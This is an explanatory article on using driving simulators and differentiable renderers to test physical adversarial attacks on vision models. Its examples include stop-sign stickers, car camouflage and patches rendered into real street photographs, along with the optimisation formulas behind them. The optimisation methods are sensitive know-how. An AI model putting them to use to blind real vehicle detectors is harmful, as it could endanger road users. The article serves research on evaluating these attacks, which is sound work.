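# Driving simulators and differentiable rendering as proxies for physical adversarial attack tests

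## What a simulated attack test replaces

A physical adversarial attack changes something in front of a sensor so that a machine-learning model misreads the scene. The attacker might stick a printed pattern on a road sign, paint a car, leave an oddly shaped object on the road or fire laser pulses at a sensor, but doesn't edit the model's input data directly. To find out how dangerous such an attack is, researchers can build it and drive a car past it. Many instead test it in a driving simulator or on a computer-rendered 3D scene, and use the result as a proxy for the road test. How useful that result is depends on which parts of the road test the computer has replaced and what the researchers want to predict.

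*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, divides a physical adversarial attack into four steps. The attacker computes a pattern and manufactures it, a sensor captures it, and the captured image misleads the model. The pattern must be much bolder than the invisible pixel changes of purely digital attacks so that a camera can register it. Even then, distortion, light or a coarse sensor can weaken or erase it.

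### A stop sign that a detector should miss

The usual test case is a stop sign. To detect signs, a car runs an object detector, a model that takes an image and returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) tried to make a detector miss a stop sign. They optimised an adversarial texture, a surface pattern designed to make a perception model err, and printed it as a poster covering the whole sign and as two rectangular stickers for its top and bottom. Researchers call a flat, local texture a patch, and one that covers a 3D object such as a car a camouflage. The victim model, the model the attack is meant to fool, was the detector YOLO v2. It divides the image into a 19-by-19 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. The attack works only if the stop-sign score stays below the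 detection threshold in every box.

The team filmed the sign from 30 feet away until it left the picture, then ran YOLO v2 on the video. Indoors, the detector found no stop sign in 202 of 236 frames with the poster (85.6%) and in 210 of 247 with the stickers (85.0%). Outdoors, it found none in 72.5% of frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers.

Those percentages are attack success rates (ASR): the share of cases in which the attack has its intended effect. Papers disagree about what counts as a case. Eykholt and colleagues divided the frames without a detected stop sign by all frames, and *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) likewise divides fooled frames by all frames of a video. The same group's earlier paper on sign classifiers, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used a stricter count:

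$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{views where the clean sign is read correctly and the patterned sign as the target}}{\text{views where the clean sign is read correctly}}$$

Suppose a model misses a clean sign in 20 of 100 frames and the patterned sign in 60, including those 20. The first formula gives 60%. The second, adapted to missed signs, excludes the 20 frames where the model missed the clean sign, which gives 40 out of 80, or 50%.

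The ASR also depends on the confidence threshold. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) attacked another detector, Faster R-CNN, and counted every detection above 30% confidence, rather than the software's default of 50%, to make the attack harder. The Faster R-CNN version in the 2018 stop-sign paper has a default threshold of 80%, so a sign that it recognises with 60% confidence counts as a successful attack. The attacker's aim affects the ASR too. One of the *ShapeShifter* videos has 405 frames of a stop sign patterned to pass for a person. The detector labelled it a person in 190 frames and a stop sign in one, and found nothing there in 214. The ASR is 47% if the aim was "person", and 99.8% if the aim was "anything but a stop sign".

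Chen and colleagues also stood an ordinary, purchased stop sign next to the printed one, and the detector found it in every frame of all three drive-by videos. Glare, distance or a generally poor detector therefore can't explain the failures on the printed sign, but any large blotch might also have hidden it from the detector. Testing that requires a control, such as an unoptimised patch or object of the same size in the same place, to separate the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of adding something. The paper shows four photographs of non-standard stop signs, some with graffiti or partly hidden, that the detector still recognised. This is some evidence against the blotch explanation, though the team picked the four by hand.

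### Optimising for an average view

A pattern that works in one photograph tends to fail in the next. Eykholt and colleagues noticed in their first detector experiments that the attack broke as soon as the sign moved to a different place in the image. The standard remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Rather than optimise the pattern for one image, they optimise its average effect over many random changes of view, scale, light and noise:

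$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) \;-\; \lambda \,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2 \Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original texture, $x'$ the attacker's version and $y_t$ the label the attacker wants. $T$ is a distribution of transformations, and each $t$ drawn from it turns the texture into an image the model might receive. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the altered object looking like the original by penalising differences in LAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches what people perceive. At each step the optimiser draws a fresh sample of transformations and follows the average gradient. To hide a stop sign, the attacker instead minimises the expected value of the highest stop-sign score in any box. The 2018 stop-sign attack does this, with extra terms that favour smooth patterns and printable colours.

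$T$ is already a small simulator. For a 3D object, $t$ includes the rendering. Athalye and colleagues rendered a textured turtle in random poses and added random camera noise, lighting changes and colour errors to imitate a 3D printer. They acknowledge that nobody can sample the true distribution of physical conditions without modelling all of the physics, so they optimise over what they call a proxy distribution and hope the result carries over. It mostly did for two printed objects. As intended, a classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and labelled a baseball an espresso in 59 of 100.

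An attack can fail under conditions that $T$ omits. The *ShapeShifter* optimisation left out the distortion caused by steep viewing angles, and at 60 degrees, the steepest angle tested, Faster R-CNN recognised all three of the strongest signs as stop signs. In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues had already mixed real photographs of signs at various distances and angles into the sampling, because synthetic changes alone may miss physical effects.

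### The chain from pattern to driving action

A real test passes the pattern through a long series of steps, each of which takes the output of the one before. As a composition of functions:

$$u = D(M(I(S(O(A(L(G(P(x)))))))))$$

A printer or paint shop ($P$) reproduces the colours of the file $x$ imperfectly. The result goes on a surface with a certain shape, gloss and position relative to the camera ($G$). Light falls on the surface ($L$) and reflects through the air ($A$), perhaps through fog or rain, and then through the lens ($O$) to the sensor. The sensor ($S$) turns the light into numbers, which image processing ($I$) turns into a picture. The perception model ($M$) processes the picture, and the driving software ($D$) selects an action $u$, such as braking. In a closed loop, $u$ affects the car's position, which changes $G$, and the chain runs again for the next frame.

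A component-level test stops at $M$, while a system-level test continues to $u$. The 2018 stop-sign experiments are component-level. Eykholt and colleagues say that they attacked the detector in isolation, and that a real system would base its decision on a majority of predictions rather than on a few frames.

A proxy replaces some of these functions with computed approximations and drops others, which amounts to assuming that the dropped functions change nothing. The main kinds of proxy differ in which functions they replace and which they drop.

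| Kind of proxy | What it computes in place of the real links | What it usually drops or keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into a photograph | Position and size of the patch, a rough stand-in for $G$ | Drops $P$ to $I$ for the patch; the rest of the photograph went through the real chain |
| Differentiable renderer, which also computes how each pixel changes with texture, shape or light | $G$, simple versions of $L$ and the camera's perspective | Drops most of $A$, $S$ and $I$ unless EOT imitates them with random noise |
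| Photorealistic engine such as CARLA | $G$, $L$, weather, an idealised camera, and the car's motion | Drops $P$ unless someone adds it; can run $M$ and $D$ in a closed loop |
| Scene rebuilt from recordings | New viewpoints of a real place, with the attacking object added | Keeps the light and camera effects of the original recording in the background |
| Lidar ray caster | Where each laser beam meets a surface, and the distance it reports | Drops the visible colour pattern; the strength of the return needs its own model |

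*Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of putting the same patch into one CARLA scene. In the first, the patch is simply pasted in and has no shadow on it, although it lies in the shaded part of a pavement. The second estimates how the scene changes the colours of a green placeholder and corrects the patch to match before pasting it, which helps but leaves visible artefacts. In the third, the engine renders the patch as a texture on an object, so it receives the same shadows, light and reflections as its surroundings. Liu, Singh and colleagues call an attack realistic if it goes through the same processing pipeline as everything else in the image. That is a sensible rule, but it guarantees consistency only with the simulated world, because any error in CARLA's light or camera affects both the patch and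 its surroundings.

In all five kinds $M$ can be the actual victim model, but an early dispute suggests that this link can still make a test misleading. The 2017 classifier attack relied on someone cropping each image to the sign by hand before the model classified it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) describes this crop-and-classify arrangement as a proxy for a detector, and reports that the signs did not fool two real detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which have to find the sign themselves. Attacks optimised directly against detectors did fool detectors the following year. The 2017 classifier attack used a real printed sign, real light and a real camera, but its result was wrong for detectors because the crop-and-classify link was artificial.

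### Why researchers turned to simulators

Road tests are slow. Printing one *ShapeShifter* sign could take more than half an hour, so the team used two printers, and they ran their drive-by tests in a parking lot at 5 to 15 miles per hour to keep other drivers away from the fake stop signs. *Towards the Realistic Evaluation of Evasion Attacks using CARLA* (Cornelius, Martin and colleagues, 2019), a talk proposal from the same four researchers, proposes using CARLA to shorten the repeated rounds of designing, fabricating and testing. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine, with traffic, weather and a choice of sensors. It can repeat a scenario exactly, which is impossible on a real road.

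One proposal for simulated testing started with a printed T-shirt that had already made a detector label its wearer a bird. The pattern still worked on a simulated pedestrian, but only from a limited set of camera positions. A new shirt optimised inside the CARLA simulator fooled the detector from further away. The proposal gives single confidence scores and no success rates, so it shows that an attack can carry over from reality to simulation but not how often.

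*Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated test that would be reckless on a real road. The researchers painted black lines across simulated streets and let a driving model, which turns camera images directly into steering and braking, drive over them in a closed loop. They measured success by whether the car left its lane or crashed, rather than by wrong labels. For right turns, they tried 375 combinations of position, angle and spacing for a pair of lines. The follow-up paper, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019), reports that one simulated episode takes 20 to 40 seconds, so a single simulator could run 375 in about two to four hours. Right turns were easy to disrupt. Straight driving withstood the first search, but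 the team managed to disrupt it with an optimiser that chose each new pattern based on earlier results. Both driving models in the first study came with the CARLA simulator and had been trained in it. The study therefore shows that these models can be made to crash in the simulator where they were trained, but leaves open whether a model trained on real roads would mistake painted lines for a kerb.

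Other researchers used simulators to design camouflage for vehicles. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) presents mosaic-like car textures found by trial and error in CARLA, without access to the detector's weights or to gradients from the renderer. *CAMOU*, an earlier and similar attack, works around the simulator's lack of gradients by training a neural network to imitate the simulator and detector together, then using that network to search for a camouflage.

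More recent tools emphasize control over test conditions. In *CARLA-based Adversarial Attack Assessment on Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2024 demonstration, Lan, Choong and colleagues cite the cost, safety and ethics of road tests, and rerun one scenario with patches from four attack methods, then with different weather. Liu and colleagues tested a defence that removes a patch by masking out the static background. It worked with a fixed camera but largely failed when the camera moved slightly. Moving the camera in the simulator took a simple change to a configuration file, whereas outdoors someone would have had to film the scene again, possibly in different light.

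### What a proxy might predict

"Simulation predicts reality" can mean at least three things. Let $s_i$ be the ASR of attack $i$ in simulation and $r_i$ its ASR in the same test on the road. A proxy predicts the absolute rate if $s_i$ is close to $r_i$. It predicts the ranking if attacks with a higher $s_i$ also have a higher $r_i$, even if the rates themselves are wrong, as when a simulator halves every success rate. It predicts only that an attack can work if an attack that beats its control object in simulation also beats it, by any margin, in reality.

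How closely a simulated test must match a physical one depends on its use. Estimating how often a car would run a stop sign requires accurate absolute rates, while a benchmark needs the correct ranking. In *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) compared three attacks on three detectors using CARLA images. They found ASA the most effective, as it cut average precision, a standard score for detection quality, by 14.51% on average, twice as much as the others. That finding matters for physical attacks only if the attacks rank in the same order outside CARLA. The black-line study needs the least agreement with physical tests, since it claims only that such crashes can happen.

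The three senses differ even when no computer graphics are involved. One example is the 2018 stop-sign experiment, with its indoor half treated as a proxy for its outdoor half. The example includes the runs in which Eykholt and colleagues showed the same kinds of sign to Faster R-CNN, for which they had not optimised the pattern.

| Victim model and attack | ASR indoors | ASR outdoors | Drop in percentage points |
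|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 13 |
| YOLO v2, stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 22 |
| Faster R-CNN, poster | 85.9% | 40.2% | 46 |
| Faster R-CNN, stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% | 40 |

All four attacks still hid the sign in some outdoor frames, but without a control object it is unclear how much of the 18.9% the pattern itself caused. The poster beat the stickers both indoors and outdoors, so the ranking of attacks held, although the indoor gap for YOLO v2 was only 0.6 points. The absolute rates fell by 13 to 46 points outdoors, so no single correction could convert indoor rates into outdoor ones. The poster also appeared equally effective against both detectors indoors, but outdoors it hid the sign from YOLO v2 nearly twice as often as from Faster R-CNN.

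## How renderers supply gradients for adversarial textures

An attacker can imitate most changes in the view of a flat poster on a stop sign by stretching and shrinking a picture of it. A painted car is harder to imitate because different panels are visible from each side, and each panel bends the pattern differently. To design camouflage for the whole car, the attacker needs an image of the painted car from any side and the gradient, which describes how that image would change if any point of the paint changed colour. CARLA supplies only the image. Researchers have found several ways to calculate the gradient, but most make the image less realistic.

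### The factor that a game engine leaves out

A vehicle texture in CARLA measures 2,048 by 2,048 pixels with three colour values each, or about 12.6 million numbers. An attacker could find the effect of one number by changing it, re-rendering the car and rerunning the detector, but would have to do this 12.6 million times to choose a single update to the texture. Computing a gradient gives all those effects at once and takes roughly as much computation as a few renders.

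Let $T$ be the texture, $I$ the rendered image and $J$ the loss that the attacker wants to reduce, such as the detector's confidence that it sees a car. By the chain rule, the effect of texture point $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial T_k} = \sum_p \frac{\partial J}{\partial I_p}\,\frac{\partial I_p}{\partial T_k}$$

where $p$ runs over the pixels of the image. The first factor describes how the loss responds to a pixel. Standard deep-learning software computes it if the attacker has the victim model's weights, which researchers call a white-box attack. The second factor describes how a pixel responds to the paint, and only the renderer can supply it.

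For a matte car in a fixed position under fixed light, the second factor is simple. In one colour channel,

$$I_p = a_p \sum_k w_{pk}\, T_k + b_p, \qquad \frac{\partial I_p}{\partial T_k} = a_p\, w_{pk}$$

The weights $w_{pk}$ specify which texture points land on pixel $p$, $a_p$ is the strength of the light there, and $b_p$ is light that reaches the camera whatever the pattern, such as fog or a glossy highlight. If a renderer gets $w$ wrong, the correction is applied to the wrong part of the car. If it gets $a$ wrong, the optimiser may concentrate its changes on a door that is really in deep shade. An error in $b$ doesn't affect the pixel's derivative with respect to the texture, but it does change the image, which the detector's own derivative depends on. The formula also ignores light that bounces between surfaces, which makes a pixel on the bumper depend on the paint on the bonnet.

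A game engine could mathematically compute these derivatives, but Unreal returns only the finished image. Shape is harder than colour because a rasterising engine assigns each pixel to one of the triangles that make up an object. Moving an edge slightly changes nothing until a pixel flips from one triangle to the next, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the flip. The chain of derivatives for geometry also has an extra link, from the corners of the triangles to the direction each surface faces, and from there to the pixels. Of the 28 works on attacks and differentiable rendering that Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) survey in *RenderBender*, 15 manipulate texture and seven manipulate geometry.

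### Searching without a gradient

*Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* keeps its trial-and-error search small by limiting it to a pattern of 16 by 16 pixels, or 768 color values. The attack enlarges each pixel into a sharp-edged block and tiles the resulting pattern over the whole car.

The search starts with 100 random patterns and keeps the 20 best. It then makes small random changes to the top five, 20 variants at a time. If a change helps, the next variants move further in the same direction. CARLA renders each candidate from 16 camera positions, and the search selects patterns by the detector's average score. The published settings require at least 1,600 patterns and 25,600 images.

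The detector found a plain black car in 91% of images taken from 96 test positions, a car with a random mosaic in 57%, and a car with a mosaic chosen by search in 39%. Random coloured blocks therefore accounted for about two thirds of the effect. When the researchers enlarged random patterns by smooth interpolation, the detector still found the car in 88% of images, so the effect depended on the blocks being sharp.

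Search has the advantage that the detector always receives CARLA's own image, with whatever shadows, gloss and weather the engine can draw. However, the pattern is crude because the same small tile must cover both the bonnet and the doors. The researchers ran all their tests in the simulator.

The clone network in *CAMOU*, which imitates the simulator and detector, supplies gradients. The CARLA search team rebuilt this method and found that the clone was accurate only within a narrow range of colours. The optimiser left that range after a few steps, and from then on the gradients were of little use and the texture fooled the clone but not the detector. The team had no code to work from, so their version may have been worse than the original. *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a *CAMOU* texture cut the precision of the YOLO-V5 detector from 92% to 74%, but it includes no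 random texture for comparison.

### Drawing the car in a simpler renderer

Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA) takes its gradients from the neural mesh renderer that Kato, Ushiku and Harada published in 2018. This renderer has no learned part, despite its name. It draws an ordinary rasterised image in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it replaces the abrupt change in pixel colour at a triangle's edge with a gradual one, which gives the optimiser an approximate gradient. PyTorch3D, an open-source library that several later attacks use, also provides a differentiable rasteriser.

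Wang and colleagues start with a CARLA image of an ordinary car and a record of where the camera stood. A segmentation network marks the car's pixels as a mask $m$. Kato's renderer draws the painted car from the same position, giving an image $O$, and the mask joins the two:

$$I_{\text{adv}} = m \cdot O + (1-m)\cdot I$$

CARLA renders the street, and the simple renderer draws the whole car. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RAUCA* that Kato's renderer uses its own light source. The car may therefore be lit from one side and the street from the other. Buildings cast no shadows on the car, and its paint doesn't reflect the road. In a foggy scene, the fog covers the houses behind the car but not the car. In the formula above, $w$ is roughly right, but $a$ and $b$ have the values for a different scene.

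Even $w$ is only approximate. Kato's renderer stores the texture as a small block of colours for each triangle, and FCA optimises those blocks. Painting or printing the pattern requires a UV map, a flat image in which each point corresponds to a place on the car. Converting the blocks to a UV map stretches and reshapes the pattern after optimisation, so the optimiser can't account for the distortion. The blocks also waste detail, because a large triangle on the roof gets the same number of colours as a tiny one beside a door handle.

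Ray tracers such as Mitsuba, which also supplies gradients, can be more realistic because they follow paths of light through the scene to compute shadows, gloss and reflections between surfaces. They can only do this for surfaces, lights and materials that someone has added to the scene. Mitsuba has no traffic or complex weather, and setting up a scene takes specialist manual work, so many researchers stay with CARLA. Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds scenes from photographs as many small coloured blobs, is also differentiable.

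### Learning the engine's light and weather

Another approach is to train a network to add what the simple renderer lacks. DTA (2022) and ACTIVE (2023), two attacks by overlapping teams, were early examples. According to Zhou and colleagues, both optimise a square pattern and use a network to render it repeated over the car, including light and shadow. ACTIVE adds depth images to place the pattern better. But when Zhou and colleagues compared the networks' output with the same car in Unreal, they found visible differences in where the pattern fell.

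RAUCA, Zhou and colleagues' own attack, leaves placement to Kato's renderer and uses a network only for light and weather. The network looks at a CARLA image of a white car in the same position and produces two maps, $A$ and $B$. The final car is

$$X = A \odot O + B$$

where $O$ is Kato's render and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. This is the earlier formula again, with a network estimating $a$ and $b$. To train it, Zhou and colleagues made 69,120 CARLA images covering 16 combinations of sun height and fog. They adjusted the network until a simple render of, say, a red car matched CARLA's image of that red car. The remaining error averaged 5.2 to 6.5 within the car's outline, depending on distance, presumably on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255.

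This design avoids a problem with the *CAMOU* clone. The clone took the texture as input, so an optimiser could choose colours absent from its training data. RAUCA's network takes only the white car as input, so its two maps stay the same whatever the pattern. For the same reason, it can't represent the pattern's own effect on the light, such as a bright door tinting the road beside it. At best, the network reproduces CARLA's lighting, including its errors. Zhou and colleagues measured the network's error on cars in preset colours, not on finished camouflage.

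An ablation, in which the researchers swapped out one component at a time, shows how much the choice of renderer can matter. In CARLA, they scored each texture by YOLOv3's average precision (AP) for cars, where a lower AP means a stronger attack.

| Texture on the simulated car | AP of YOLOv3 in CARLA |
|---|---|
| Normal paint | 0.70 |
| Random texture | 0.62 |
| Optimised with Kato's renderer, one weather | 0.60 |
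| Optimised with Kato's renderer, 16 weathers | 0.64 |
| Optimised with RAUCA's renderer, one weather | 0.42 |
| Optimised with RAUCA's renderer, 16 weathers | 0.30 |

Textures optimised with Kato's renderer alone performed barely better than random ones. Adding more weather conditions made the result slightly worse, even though expectation over transformation (EOT) would suggest that variety helps. Zhou and colleagues argue that the fog and darkness affected only the background, so the car stood out more and more from its surroundings, which drove the optimisation "in the wrong direction".

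*Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same team, weakens the case against simple renderers. A texture optimised with Kato's renderer cut YOLOv3's AP from 0.648 for normal paint to 0.078. But the team had also simulated a sticker rather than car paint, varied the camera positions more, and added random changes of brightness, contrast and scale during optimisation. They didn't test which of these changes improved the simple renderer's results. The learned light still helped, lowering the average AP over six detectors from 0.201 to 0.091.

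Kato's code can turn a UV map into blocks of colour but can't pass gradients back to the map, so Zhou and colleagues wrote the missing step in the follow-up. Many of the map's pixels still received no gradient, because the code samples the map only at certain points. Those pixels kept their random starting colours, and most of the finished map looked like noise. The team then reversed the loop so that it visits every pixel of the map, which produced a clear pattern but lowered the average AP only from 0.091 to 0.082. In CARLA, at least, exact placement mattered much less than light.

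Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *CNCA*, replace Kato's renderer with PyTorch3D, again with a network that adds CARLA's light and weather. Their texture comes from Stable Diffusion, which generates images from a written prompt. The gradient runs back through the detector, the renderer and the generator to a list of numbers attached to the prompt. Limiting those numbers keeps the pattern close to what the prompt describes. In CARLA, this more natural-looking pattern was about as effective as ACTIVE, with an average AP over six detectors of 0.495 compared with 0.504 for ACTIVE and 0.678 for a random texture. Lyu and colleagues didn't run RAUCA in the same test.

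### Why the optimiser's own score is too high

A poor renderer can make an attack weaker, but it can also make it look stronger than it is. Let $s(T)$ be the ASR of texture $T$ in the renderer used for optimisation and $r(T)$ its ASR in the test that matters, on a road or in a better renderer. The renderer's error is $e(T) = s(T) - r(T)$. The optimiser looks for the texture $\hat{T}$ with the highest $s$. Call the texture with the highest $r$ $T^*$. By definition $s(\hat{T}) \ge s(T^*)$ and $r(\hat{T}) \le r(T^*)$, and subtracting gives

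$$e(\hat{T}) \;\ge\; e(T^*)$$

So even if the renderer is accurate on average for textures chosen in advance, it will tend to overestimate the one the optimiser picks.

Suppose that 100 textures would each hide a car in 40% of road images, but the renderer's score is 10 points too high for half of them and 10 points too low for the rest. The average score is right, but the optimiser will pick a texture that scored 50%. When it can adjust 12.6 million numbers instead of choosing among 100 textures, it is far more able to find a pattern that depends on rendering flaws such as a missing shadow or an unnaturally clean edge. In the failed *CAMOU* rebuild, an extreme case, the score kept improving only on the clone.

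EOT reduces the problem by randomising conditions, since a pattern that needs one exact brightness will fail in most of the random samples. It doesn't help with an error that is the same in every sample. If the renderer never casts a shadow on the car, the optimiser gets no information about where shadows fall, however much the contrast varies.

The FCA texture's scores differ widely between tests. Wang and colleagues report that their texture cut Faster R-CNN's precision from 86% to 34%. Their training and test images came from the same ready-made CARLA dataset, so Kato's renderer presumably drew the painted car in both. When Zhou and colleagues put the published FCA texture on a car in CARLA itself, Faster R-CNN's AP fell only from 0.761 to 0.654, no lower than with a random texture (0.652). In the follow-up, the FCA texture beat a random one, with an AP of 0.453 against 0.562 in weather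 that the team hadn't used for optimisation.

These results don't give a clean estimate of the bias, because the studies used different precision scores and different weather, and Zhou and colleagues were promoting their own attack. A clean estimate would require changing only the renderer while keeping the texture, detector and camera positions the same. Hull and colleagues mention a few studies that come close. Two of them optimised textures or shapes in a differentiable renderer, then tested them in Blender or Unity, which are ordinary graphics programs. Another rebuilt objects from photographs and tested them in Blender and MeshLab. If an attack also works in the second renderer, its success doesn't depend on errors unique to the first, but both renderers may share a fault such as an idealised camera.

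### Combining two renderers

Two attacks from 2025 use a differentiable renderer for the gradient and a more realistic one for at least part of the image. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, call theirs PAV-Camou. A physically based renderer imitates how real surfaces reflect light, and they use CARLA in that role. CARLA draws the street and an ordinary car, while PyTorch3D draws the same car with the adversarial pattern on some of its panels. A mask $P$ covers only those panels:

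$$I_o = I'_d \cdot P + I_p \cdot (1-P)$$

Here $I_p$ is CARLA's image and $I'_d$ is PyTorch3D's image after random changes to brightness and contrast. To find the mask, the team renders a two-tone car in PyTorch3D without directional or point lights, because highlights on the bodywork could make the two tones overlap.

PAV-Camou's equation resembles FCA's, but its mask is smaller. FCA replaces the whole car, including windows and wheels, whereas PAV-Camou replaces only the patterned panels and keeps CARLA's rendering of the rest. The detector receives a more realistic image of the car, so the optimiser is less likely to produce a pattern that works only next to poorly rendered windows. The pattern itself is no more realistic, because PyTorch3D still renders it without CARLA's shadows or reflections, and random brightness changes are only a rough substitute for them.

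Liu and colleagues also adjust the UV map by hand beforehand so that a flat print will fit the curved panels with little stretching. They tested both ideas by sticking printed patterns on a 1:20 model car and counting the video frames in which a detector found it. Faster R-CNN found the car in 9.1% of frames with the full method, 50.0% when they optimised with PyTorch3D alone, and 45.5% when they left out the UV adjustment. The differences were larger for YOLOv3, which found it in 1.1%, 78.4% and 79.5% of frames respectively. The last two figures are higher than the 62.5% for the unpainted model, which suggests that something besides the renderer affects the results. The percentages all fit counts out of just 88 frames, and the comparison appears to rest on one printed pattern per version. Still, it suggests that placement matters more for a real print than it did in CARLA.

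UNDREAM, the software that Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, present, goes further and lets Unreal Engine 5 draw the entire image, pattern included. Before an attack starts, a script copies the positions of the camera and the target object from each Unreal frame into a matching Mitsuba scene, converting axes, rotations and units. Each round then runs as follows:

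1. Unreal renders the sequence with the current texture on the object.
2. The victim model processes the images, and the software computes the loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Mitsuba receives that gradient and carries it back from the pixels to the texture.
4. The attack algorithm changes the texture accordingly.
5. The software writes the new texture back into Unreal, and the next round begins.

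The chain rule now takes its two factors from different renderers:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial T_k} \approx \sum_p \left.\frac{\partial J}{\partial I_p}\right|_{I = I^{\text{Unreal}}} \frac{\partial I_p^{\text{Mitsuba}}}{\partial T_k}$$

The object must occupy the same pixels in Unreal and Mitsuba, or the corrections will be applied in the wrong places. To check this alignment, Phute and colleagues render a plain white version of the object in Mitsuba. The conversion steps they list cover positions and cameras but not Unreal's lights, weather or materials. A texture point that is in shade in Unreal could therefore get a gradient as if it were in full light.

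That kind of error is less harmful here than in FCA. A bad gradient from Mitsuba may waste steps or weaken the final texture, but it can't directly inflate the score, because the score comes from Unreal's images. The optimiser can still find patterns that depend on Unreal's own errors.

Phute and colleagues attacked DETR, a transformer-based detector, with two standard algorithms that follow the gradient in small steps and cap the total change to the texture. They report that classification accuracy fell from 100% to 9.5% and that detection mAP, the average precision taken over all object classes, fell from 100% to 6.9%. Their results table supports the accuracy figure but not the mAP figure, because the lowest mAP it lists is 14.3%, at the loosest cap, which allows any colour. At the tightest cap, accuracy was 33.0% and mAP was 40.2% or 45.3%, depending on the algorithm.

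The drop is large either way, but the experiment has no control object, so a random texture might account for much of it, as it did in the CARLA search. Phute and colleagues don't compare UNDREAM with a texture optimised in Mitsuba alone, a comparison that would show whether the link to Unreal helps. They also don't report tests on sequences other than those used for optimisation. Such tests matter because the optimiser mostly changes the parts of an object that the camera sees. On a sphere, the far side kept its original colours.

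Phute and colleagues put textures on a sphere, a bin, a car and an umbrella inside Unreal, but didn't print or photograph any of them. In their introduction, they criticise earlier attacks for ignoring light and materials during optimisation, which they argue casts doubt on whether those attacks would work in the physical world. UNDREAM includes Unreal's light and materials in the images that the optimiser works from, but whether its textures would still work when printed and seen through a real camera remains untested.

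## Attacks rendered into recordings of real scenes

In CARLA or Unreal, someone has to model every building and every light. A recording of a real street already contains real buildings, weather and camera noise, so some researchers keep the recording and render only the attack. The simplest version draws a patch onto a sign in an ordinary photograph. A more ambitious version rebuilds a whole object or place from many photographs, so that a virtual camera can view it from new positions. Researchers also rebuild lidar scenes from recordings. Using recordings leaves less room for simulation errors, but the attacking surface, which matters most, is still artificial.

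### Patches on 14,651 real signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, started with 8,433 street photographs from around the world and worked out how a patch would look on each of the 14,651 traffic signs in them. Their software traces a sign's outline and fits a polygon or ellipse to it. For most signs, four points on that shape determine a perspective transform, which tilts and stretches a flat patch to lie on the sign. Two numbers describe the lighting. The brightness $b$ is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and the contrast $a$ is the distance from there to the 80th percentile. A patch $P$ becomes $aP + b$ before it goes into the photograph $X$. The formula in the preprint, *REAP* (2022), amounts to

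$$X' = m \odot G(aP + b) + (1 - m) \odot X$$

where $G$ is the perspective transform and $m$ a mask that marks where the transformed patch lies. RAUCA's formula for a painted car is similar, but RAUCA estimates light separately for each pixel. REAP has one $a$ and one $b$ per sign, so a patch can't be half in shadow.

To choose these transforms, the team photographed 11 signs in four settings, each with and without a real patch, and rendered the patch into the photograph that lacked it. The best lighting method had an average error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team compared only the corners and pixel values of the real and rendered patches. They did not test whether the two kinds of patch fool a detector equally often, though the 44 pairs would have allowed it.

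Hingun and colleagues then compared REAP with a simulation method common in earlier papers, which pastes one digital picture of a sign onto random street backgrounds and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. Their attack success rate (ASR) excludes signs that the detector misses even without a patch, and counts both missed and mislabelled signs as successes. The hardened detectors in the table had adversarial training, which means that their training images included attack patches. The small patch is a 10-inch square, and the large attack uses two patches of 10 by 20 inches.

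| Detector | Small patch, simple simulation | Small patch, real photographs | Large patches, simple simulation | Large patches, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, hardened | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, hardened | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
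| DINO, hardened | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The simple simulation gives a higher ASR in every row, and the gap varies too much for a fixed correction to remove it. The simulation could also mislead someone choosing a defence. With the small patch, hardened YOLOF looks as vulnerable as ordinary Faster R-CNN in the simple simulation, but on real photographs its ASR is only a third as high. Larger patches work better in both tests. Across the 11 classes of sign, however, Hingun and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two tests' ASRs.

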